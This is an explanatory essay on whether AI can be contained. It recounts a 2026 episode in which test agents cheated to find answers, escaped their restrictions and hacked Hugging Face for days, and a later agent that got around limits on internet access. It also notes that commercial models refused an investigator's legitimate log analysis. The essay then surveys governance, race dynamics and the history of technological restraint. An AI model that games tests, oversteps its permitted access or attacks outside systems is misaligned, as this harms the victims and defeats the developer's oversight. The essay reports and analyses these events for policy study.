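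The agents were trying to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

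| Date in 2026 | What happened | Layer that acted | Legal duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet | Technical, without an adequate response | Choice |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it | Technical, then cultural | Apparently choice |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected the activity, linked it to Hugging Face and announced its role | Technical, then cultural | Apparently choice |
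| August | OpenAI delayed training and published a report, as did two outside groups | Cultural | Choice |
| September | Senators and state attorneys general demanded answers | Political and legal | Officials used existing powers |
| Late September | OpenAI paused work again and shelved a model | Cultural | Choice |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House accord | Political | Choice |
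| October–November | Federal and Delaware officials issued subpoenas | Legal | Duty to respond |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Legal | Duty to answer in court |

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face discovered the attack through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort serious warnings from routine ones. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it.

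OpenAI's security alert came three days later, on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, the day after it made the connection.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message exchange, so they had the affected system repaired and allowed testing to resume. The agents soon found new ways out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company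 missed or failed to act on. In Reason's terms, this was a latent failure, because the company had the information but no reliable way to get it to the people in charge.

The company ran the test, monitored it and judged whether it was safe to continue. Pressure to finish the research could affect all three tasks, so they were not independent controls. The first effective response came from an organisation with its own systems and its own reasons to look for intruders.

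Safeguards on commercial AI models then hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

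### Disclosure on the company's terms

Neither company said that a law had required its public announcement. California's reporting law was in force, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and it is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met the part of its definition of a reportable incident that covers deception. Other laws may require a company to notify people whose data an intruder has reached, but they don't require a full public account of why an AI model attacked someone.

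OpenAI's early statements were short. By late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed technical account and OpenAI had added a seven-point update, and Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI to say more. Concern for its reputation can therefore force a company to disclose information, but this works best when an identifiable victim is also speaking publicly. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no second account to check against OpenAI's.

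On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of analysis. OpenAI had asked for the outside analysis and limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period included many of the key events, but it left out the warnings in May and June and most of the week when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network before the alert on 19 July. The public depended on OpenAI's own report for those periods. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

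OpenAI's report was nevertheless quite critical of the company. It traced the agents' behaviour partly to training that rewarded cheating, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the report called the episode a failure of alignment as much as of security. On that view, stronger isolation would have contained the agents but would not have changed what they were trying to do.

### Pauses with no outside referee

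After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. On 18 August it said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and on 28 August it restarted its largest planned run. On 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

A second pause followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would stop other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope during internal tests.

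These decisions were costly, so they are evidence that company norms can restrain behaviour. But OpenAI was also under investigation, had a damaged reputation and had a commercial interest in models that obey instructions, and outsiders cannot separate these motives. No regulator ordered the pauses or set conditions for ending them. OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and nothing required its competitors to wait.

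### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials began to use their legal powers in September. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for answers. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information. Pennsylvania's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was an internal prototype never intended for the public. The difference matters because laws about released products would not have covered an internal prototype.

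The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's justice department subpoenaed OpenAI in November, a year after approving the company's restructuring as a for-profit business. A court can punish a company for ignoring a subpoena, but not for ignoring a senator's letter or a journalist's question.

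California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November, after its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation in September and later issued a subpoena. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI. Bonta argues that the company misled the public about its safety and that the attack was the predictable result of putting growth first.

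The suit also suggests that compulsory investigation can reveal cases that voluntary disclosure leaves out. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, relaying an NBC story, reports that the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had published only 27. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and they don't measure how serious each case was. OpenAI had said in July that its review had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. If the figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases before the state investigated.

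Bonta wants fines of $2,500 per violation and requirements for monitoring and secure test environments (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The other remedies matter more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order would turn some of OpenAI's promises into legal duties, but a contested case could take years.

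OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This has some support, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's reply also shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits, which bind the defendant while its competitors continue as before. The campaign group Public Citizen and other organisations have separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

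The accord falls between a promise and a law. It requires companies to control models' access to computer systems, which closely matches what went wrong in July, but it came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and added no penalty. Incident reporting and outside audits, the two measures experts had rated most highly in 2024, were largely at OpenAI's discretion throughout the episode.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

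Peter Barnett works at the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more capable AI. In his paper, he asks whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they later decided to. People who oppose a halt may also want to know this.

Barnett imagines an international agreement that prohibits training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let rivals check that they comply. People could keep using existing models. The plan concentrates on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

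He then lists 15 developments, which he calls pathways, that could make such an agreement unworkable. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Nobody can track existing chips; nobody can track new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips |
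| Weaker training limits | More efficient training; new methods, including longer running time for better answers | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate by itself | | |
| Political obstacles | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

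Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Deleting such a model would not solve the problem. Training normally produces many copies on different machines, and the files of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. OpenAI says it encrypted and restricted the model behind the July attack, but outsiders have the same difficulty confirming that no other copy exists.

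One pathway can also lead to another. In Barnett's scheme, eight of the other fourteen pathways can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Untracked chips can let someone train one in secret, and a war between the United States and China could make each side desperate enough for an advantage to build one. Once the model exists, it can be released, and governments must monitor all the machines that could run it, which far outnumber those that could train it.

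Some of these effects reinforce each other. When states refuse inspections, chips become harder to track, and as more chips go untracked, other states have less reason to trust inspections. Companies with political influence can encourage dependence on AI, and that dependence strengthens the companies. More efficient training makes small computing sites more useful, and methods for combining those sites make each gain in efficiency harder to control.

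Barnett's ratings are judgements, and he gives no probabilities. For example, he calls company influence reversible, but Collingridge would have expected it to become entrenched along with the technology. The paper also evaluates one demanding kind of restraint. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training may not apply to a system based on legal liability or company reports. A government that wanted only faster incident reports could get them even after chips had spread widely.

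His strongest argument is that governments may notice a point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell in advance which model will be dangerous. He therefore recommends early steps well short of a halt, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, and requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents. He also wants the United States and China to share the locations of major data centres, which goes much further than a channel for reporting accidents.

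Support for these steps varies. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, incident reporting ranked at or near the top for most risks. Requiring developers to register large training runs in advance, which is closer to Barnett's regime, was among the four lowest-rated measures for every kind of risk. The survey dates from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

### How long the choke points last

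Efficiency gains gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If developers need *g* times less computing power each year to reach the same ability, the time until the requirement has fallen by a factor of *F* is

years = log *F* / log *g*

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. The table starts with a model that takes 100,000 chips to train and assumes that the chips and the length of training stay the same.

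| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 100 chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Better chips would shorten these times. The fastest rates may not last, and a restriction on chips would slow the discovery of more efficient methods, which takes experiments on large clusters. Control over large clusters would also still matter for anyone who wanted the most capable model of the day. But the estimates vary so widely that nobody can say with confidence whether a choke point on training a given model will last two years or ten.

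Open-weight models shorten the time further, because nobody who downloads one needs to train it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards and run it privately, so the developer can't monitor them or cut them off as it could with a closed model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the gap didn't necessarily shrink by nine months.

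Open-weight models still trailed the best closed models in late 2026. On an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's leading closed model scored 58 in September. Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its own model, the highest among the open-weight models it compared. OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in July. OpenAI benefits from presenting the danger as industry-wide, but its forecast is consistent with Epoch's figures.

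If the three-month lag applied to hacking ability, open-weight models would have caught up by about October 2026 with the models that were publicly available in July. The unreleased model that led the attack was more capable, so matching it would probably take longer. The external auditors promised under the White House accord are due by 31 December, five and a half months after the intrusion.

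## Is containment possible?

If open-weight models keep catching up within months, controls on the best closed models may gain societies only a short delay. Several writers think this is true of every useful technology, however many controls a society combines. Suleyman himself titled the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* "Containment Is Not Possible", as Boston notes, though he spends much of the book looking for a way around that conclusion. The case against containment runs roughly like this:

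1. Useful technologies have always spread.
2. Competition punishes anyone who gives one up.
3. Nobody can recall knowledge once it is public.
4. Nobody can separate the safe uses of a general-purpose technology from the dangerous ones.
5. So any attempt to contain a useful general-purpose technology will fail.

Suleyman's book contains a version of each premise. According to a review from Air University, it lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread around the world. SuperSummary lists the incentives he sees behind the present wave: national pride and strategic need, arms races, the open culture of research, profit, global problems and ego. Suleyman (2025) argues in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* that inventors cannot control what follows from their inventions. Henry Ford had no power to prevent car crashes, and the physicists who built the atomic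 bomb had none to prevent a nuclear war. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) quote him calling the new technologies powerful "precisely because they are fundamentally general".

Others accept the conclusion more readily. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, and their article ends by advertising for engineers, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who listed the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.)

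### Have useful technologies always spread?

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, searched the past thousand years for technologies that a nation, culture or religious group had officially banned. In *The Futility of Prohibition* he reports finding about 40 bans. Few lasted much longer than the technology would have stayed in use anyway, and more recent bans were shorter. He concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements."

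Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only those that had ended, which biases it towards short bans. On a chart drawn in 2010, a ban from 1990 could appear only if it had lasted less than 20 years, while one from 1600 could have lasted four centuries. Modern bans would look shorter even if they were just as durable as old ones. Suleyman's list of 24 general-purpose technologies has a similar weakness. All of them spread widely, but people usually call a technology general-purpose only after it has done so.

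Simultaneous invention is better evidence. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who compiled 1,546 cases of invention to study this pattern. If one inventor had not made the telephone, another probably would have soon afterwards. So persuading a single laboratory to stop will rarely prevent an invention. But these catalogues contain only things people invented, and they don't show what societies did with an invention afterwards.

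People can take a long time to pursue even very valuable inventions. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

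Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, collected many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. The list also includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the world's nuclear weapons programmes. Like Kelly, Maas includes a gun ban in Tokugawa Japan, which never really banned guns, so each entry needs checking.

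### A strong case, a doubtful one and a reversal

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for resisted technological temptations, which it defines as cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. The definition excludes inventions that people dropped for being useless or too expensive.

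**Human challenge trials** are a good example. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can produce results much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials of various kinds between 1970 and 2018, so they knew how to run them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month. Yet nobody used one to test a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

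Governments were competing fiercely for vaccines in 2020, and Russia and China approved some before large trials had finished. No treaty banned challenge trials, but medical ethics and review boards still held the rivals back. Reviewers also had a personal reason for caution, since people would blame them for a death in a trial they had approved but not for deaths caused by delay. The main uncertainty is how tempted the companies were. AI Impacts notes in one article that society would have received most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine, and a company like Pfizer might have earned little more from it. The size of that benefit is also uncertain, since that article gives it as many thousands of lives, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at between 100,000 and a million.

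The early electric car is much weaker evidence, because petrol's practical advantages could explain why it won. Maas says that electric cars once had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars, but declined because buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. But petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours of energy per kilogram, while the lead-acid batteries of the period held around 20. Even if an engine wasted 85 percent of its fuel, a kilogram of petrol did about 90 times as much work as a kilogram of battery. Drivers could also refuel in minutes, and many farms had no electricity to charge a car.

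British dairies used electric milk floats for much of the twentieth century because the rounds were short and the vehicles could recharge overnight. This suggests that taste was not the main reason electric vehicles did badly elsewhere, since it should have hurt them equally wherever buyers shared it. Taste may have played some part, because a car that sold poorly attracted less money for better batteries. But nobody was trying to restrain a dangerous technology, so we can learn very little about containment from this case, whichever explanation is right.

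**Research on geoengineering** shows how restraint can end. In 1974, scientists proposed that reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. For three decades, the subject was taboo and most climate scientists avoided it. In 2006, Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, argued in a leading climate journal that scientists should research it. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within about two years after the taboo ended.

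The taboo was easy to enforce because the scientific community was small, but this also meant that one respected member could end it. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer. A Harvard team gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024, but a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor tests the following year. No country has tried to cool the whole planet this way. AI Impacts doesn't find this surprising, because the particles would work within months or years, so governments can wait until warming does them more harm.

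### What the surveys leave out

Surveys like these can undercount restraint because people remember weapons that armies used and treaties that failed, while a machine that was never built may be recorded only in a footnote or a classified memo. Maas adds that historians who find an abandoned project may wrongly assume it could never have worked.

Counts of successful containment can be too high, because some abandoned projects couldn't have worked. Maas says the United States dropped Excalibur, a plan to power space lasers with nuclear explosions, because of risks and treaty commitments. But scientists also disputed whether its tests had succeeded. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles made them largely unnecessary.

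A made-up example shows how far these errors could distort the count. Suppose that societies adopt 70 of 100 workable and tempting technologies and hold back from the other 30. If records survive for only ten of those 30, restraint seems to occur in ten cases out of 80, or about 13 percent. If historians also mistake 20 unworkable projects for cases of restraint, the figure becomes 30 out of 100, which happens to match the true rate. With 40 such mistakes, it rises to 42 percent. The surveys can show that restraint happens, which is enough to refute a claim that useful technologies always spread, but they can't show how often it happens because nobody knows the real numbers.

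### When a rival can be trusted to abstain

Competition is a more serious obstacle. Suleyman writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions", because governments want both to restrain a technology and to lead in it. Grace tests this reasoning with a game in which two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A side that builds loses one unit, but if it builds alone, it takes ten units from the other. Building may also carry a chance of destroying everything, in which case both sides lose ten. The table gives one side's average result.

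| Chance that building causes disaster | Neither builds | You build alone | Your rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If there is no chance of disaster, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each side prefers to build only if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If disaster is certain, building is never worthwhile.

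With these numbers, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, so mutual abstention becomes stable once *p* passes 45 percent. That threshold is high because the game treats a disaster as no worse than losing to the rival. A 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, lets the two differ. If *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the loss from disaster, abstaining is stable when

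*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, since a rival who abstains cannot win, but it does make trusting the rival more dangerous.

Trust depends on whether each side would notice the other cheating. Suppose, in Grace's game, that a secret builder has a chance *d* of discovery in time for the rival to build too. With no risk of disaster, cheating is worth

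9(1 − *d*) − *d* = 9 − 10*d*

so an agreement holds only if discovery is more than 90 percent likely. If building has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster, the value of cheating is 3 − 7*d*, and a 43 percent chance of discovery is enough. Inspectors can therefore miss more when both sides have more to fear from the technology itself. Sanctions on a cheat would lower the required chance further.

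These results depend on what leaders believe about the risk. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent and the other at 2 percent, the second may build even though the first would gladly abstain. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) warns against inferring the incentives from the behaviour. The fact that several countries are racing to build AI doesn't make it wise to have the most powerful system.

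Speed isn't always the best response, even to a rival who is already racing. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of one side's safety work passes to the other. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best choice is still to work entirely on safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace admits that her models are crude and that different assumptions reverse the advice, but they do show that competition alone doesn't make racing the best choice.

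Rivals also sometimes abstain without an agreement. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but no one is confirmed to have cloned a person, even in countries with no specific ban. The Mechanize founders accept this as a counterexample, but reply that the temptation has been weak because cloned people would take decades to give a country any advantage. That objection is fair, and it also applies to CFCs, because they had substitutes. The founders propose nuclear weapons as the proper test, because nothing else can do the same job. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most governments that considered getting them gave up the idea.

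### Knowledge and general use

Public knowledge is very hard to withdraw. Britain once banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and the Mechanize founders note that this policy collapsed within five years as copies spread on the internet. Secrecy can also reveal a discovery. American physicists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and warned Stalin.

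Making a technology takes materials and practical skill as well as knowledge of how it works. A physics student can learn how a nuclear bomb works without being able to get plutonium. Practical skill fades without use. In the 2000s, American engineers found they could no longer make Fogbank, a material in some older nuclear warheads, and took years to relearn the process. Limits on use can also slow the growth of knowledge. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power stations were getting cheaper to build until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and the chances to learn from building them. The claim that knowledge cannot be taken back is strongest for software, because people can run a copied program without learning how to write it.

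Dangerous uses are also easier to separate from ordinary ones in some technologies than in others. Laboratories use gene editing every day on plants, animals and human cells, yet most countries with a policy on the question forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This limit works fairly well because a pregnancy requires a clinic and a patient, and results in a child whom doctors can examine. Dangerous AI work has no comparable sign. As AI Impacts points out, officials would soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but a data centre that is training an AI model may look much like one that is updating a search engine.

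### Four kinds of success

People who disagree about whether containment is possible often define success differently. Preventing a technology from ever existing, for example, is far harder than making drivers pass a test.

| Sense of success | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent absence | Cloned people, 10-gigaton bombs | Lasts only so far, and the temptation was weak |
| Few holders | Nuclear weapons | Requires constant effort, and the holders keep the danger |
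| Delay | Research on geoengineering | Helps only if people use the time |
| Use within limits | Aircraft, embryo research, gene editing | Some people break the limits |

The historical evidence is strongest for limiting how a technology is used, which is routine for dangerous but valuable technologies. Delay is also common, although many of the longest delays in Maas's survey were accidental. English investors, for example, neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The evidence that a technology can be kept to a few holders comes largely from nuclear weapons, which need rare materials. The evidence is weakest for preventing a technology permanently, especially one that offers a quick and large advantage.

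The argument from inevitability is therefore convincing mainly against the claim that a technology can be kept out of the world permanently. Among the argument's supporters, the Mechanize founders say that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, and Kelly accepts that a delay can give people time to find a better replacement, as happened with CFCs. Suleyman's definition of containment includes limiting a technology as well as closing it down, so a society can contain a technology that it could never abolish. But if a single use could cause a catastrophe, limits that most people obey would not be enough.

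### Why AI is a harder case

Maas argues that his examples do not offer a reliable plan for AI. He identifies three features that helped single governments or institutions hold back in the past. Some technologies needed a long development programme with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way. Some belonged to one institution, which could end them with a single decision. The public strongly disliked others. Only an air force would buy a nuclear-powered bomber, and it was useless until it flew, whereas many companies develop AI and can sell each new model while they work on the next. Maas adds that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible.

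Public aversion may have changed since he wrote in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Most of the abandoned projects in his survey attracted less concern than that. But this concern has not yet produced a norm like the one that stopped vaccine researchers. Such a norm would require engineers to regard some AI experiments as unthinkable.

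AI Impacts sees further obstacles to such a norm. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was small, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. The risks of most earlier technologies also grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear power stations, for example, produced about twice as much waste as one. But if one AI system could endanger the whole world, regulation as strict as that for nuclear power would still allow too many failures.

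Maas suggests that governments could also influence AI by redirecting investment in the hardware it runs on. In his survey, he lists neural networks, the method today's AI systems use, as a technology that may have been delayed by decades because early funding and computers favoured other approaches. No regulator planned that delay, and it ended after researchers found that graphics chips made for video games ran neural networks well.

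## The costs of containment and the danger of abused power

A society that holds back a technology loses whatever good the technology would have done, and it has to give someone the power to decide what to hold back. Some critics oppose containment for these reasons even where it would work. Others would rather help societies withstand misuse.

### The cost of delay: Golden Rice

The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and his colleagues genetically modified rice to make it in the grain too, which turns the grain yellow. They intended this Golden Rice for poor families who eat little else. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that vitamin A deficiency was blinding 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them died within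 a year of losing their sight.

The developers of Golden Rice expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but no country had approved the rice by 2013. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted it as safe to eat in 2017 and 2018. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace petitioned against the permit, and a Philippine appeals court revoked it in April 2024 because the judges thought the science on the rice's safety was still uncertain. Bangladesh still hadn't ruled on an application it received in 2017.

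The agricultural economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years between 2002 and 2012 because Golden Rice was delayed. Each of these is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. An earlier study had put India's total loss from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million such years annually. Wesseler and Zilberman used that study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 a year, or 9 percent.

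Over ten years that comes to 2.04 million. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and the paper discounts them by 3 percent a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay to a benefit that would otherwise continue indefinitely removes

1 − 1/1.03¹⁰ ≈ 25.6 percent

of its value. The paper values the whole future benefit at 5.57 million life years, and 25.6 percent of that is about 1.4 million.

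Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. The answer was at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. In their model, a feared and irreversible harm counts for more than an ordinary cost, because waiting may show that the fear was groundless. The extra weight is

(*r* + *h*) / (*r* + (1 − *q*)*h*)

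where *r* is the discount rate, *q* is the chance that the fear proves groundless and 1/*h* is the number of years until the government expects to know. With their values (about 3 percent, 50 percent and ten years), a dollar of feared harm counts as $1.63. If the government expects an answer in two years, it counts as $1.89. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new alarm shortly before a decision.

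### Was regulation to blame?

The estimate assumes that the rice was ready in 2002 and that only the lack of approval held it back. The first version had 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and developers published a much richer one only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop for Asian farmers, reported that its trial lines yielded less than comparable local varieties. According to AgWeb's *Golden Rice Separates Reason, Radicalism*, a member of the project's board expected the first approval requests only in 2016 or early 2017. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and technology, argued in 2016 that the delay was due more to these problems with the crop than to activists.

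Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity* gives the opposing view. Greenpeace calls golden rice a "failure" because it had made no impact after almost 20 years, while Potrykus blames that almost entirely on opposition to genetically modified food. Regulation can also delay a crop long before anyone applies for approval. For example, regulators preferred plants without the antibiotic-resistance genes that scientists use as markers, and removing these takes considerable time and effort. In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and still concluded that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years.

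Regulation probably slowed the breeding, but it is hard to blame regulation for the whole decade from 2002, as the estimate does. The case against regulators and courts is stronger for the years after 2017, when they had a finished application to judge.

Delaying a useful technology can do permanent harm. A child who goes blind before Golden Rice arrives doesn't recover when it does, and Wesseler and Zilberman classed about 74 percent of the rice's health benefits as irreversible. This weakens a common defense of containment, that a delay is temporary and a catastrophe is permanent. A better defense is that controls should match the worst plausible harm. Farmers can stop planting a disappointing variety, and nobody has shown how Golden Rice could kill millions of people. Its delay is therefore a strong argument against demanding certainty about a modest risk, but a much weaker one against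 restricting the construction of a mirror bacterium. AI is harder to judge this way because people disagree about how bad its worst plausible harm is.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a society might one day need far stronger controls than it has now. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* recounts, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

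Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because fissile material is hard to make. Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's thought experiment about a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics or eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electricity.

His argument can be set out in four steps:

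1. If people keep inventing, they will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and some people and states would use a destructive capability.
3. The world can't count on halting invention or on removing every destructive motive.
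4. So a general ability to survive such capabilities requires much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

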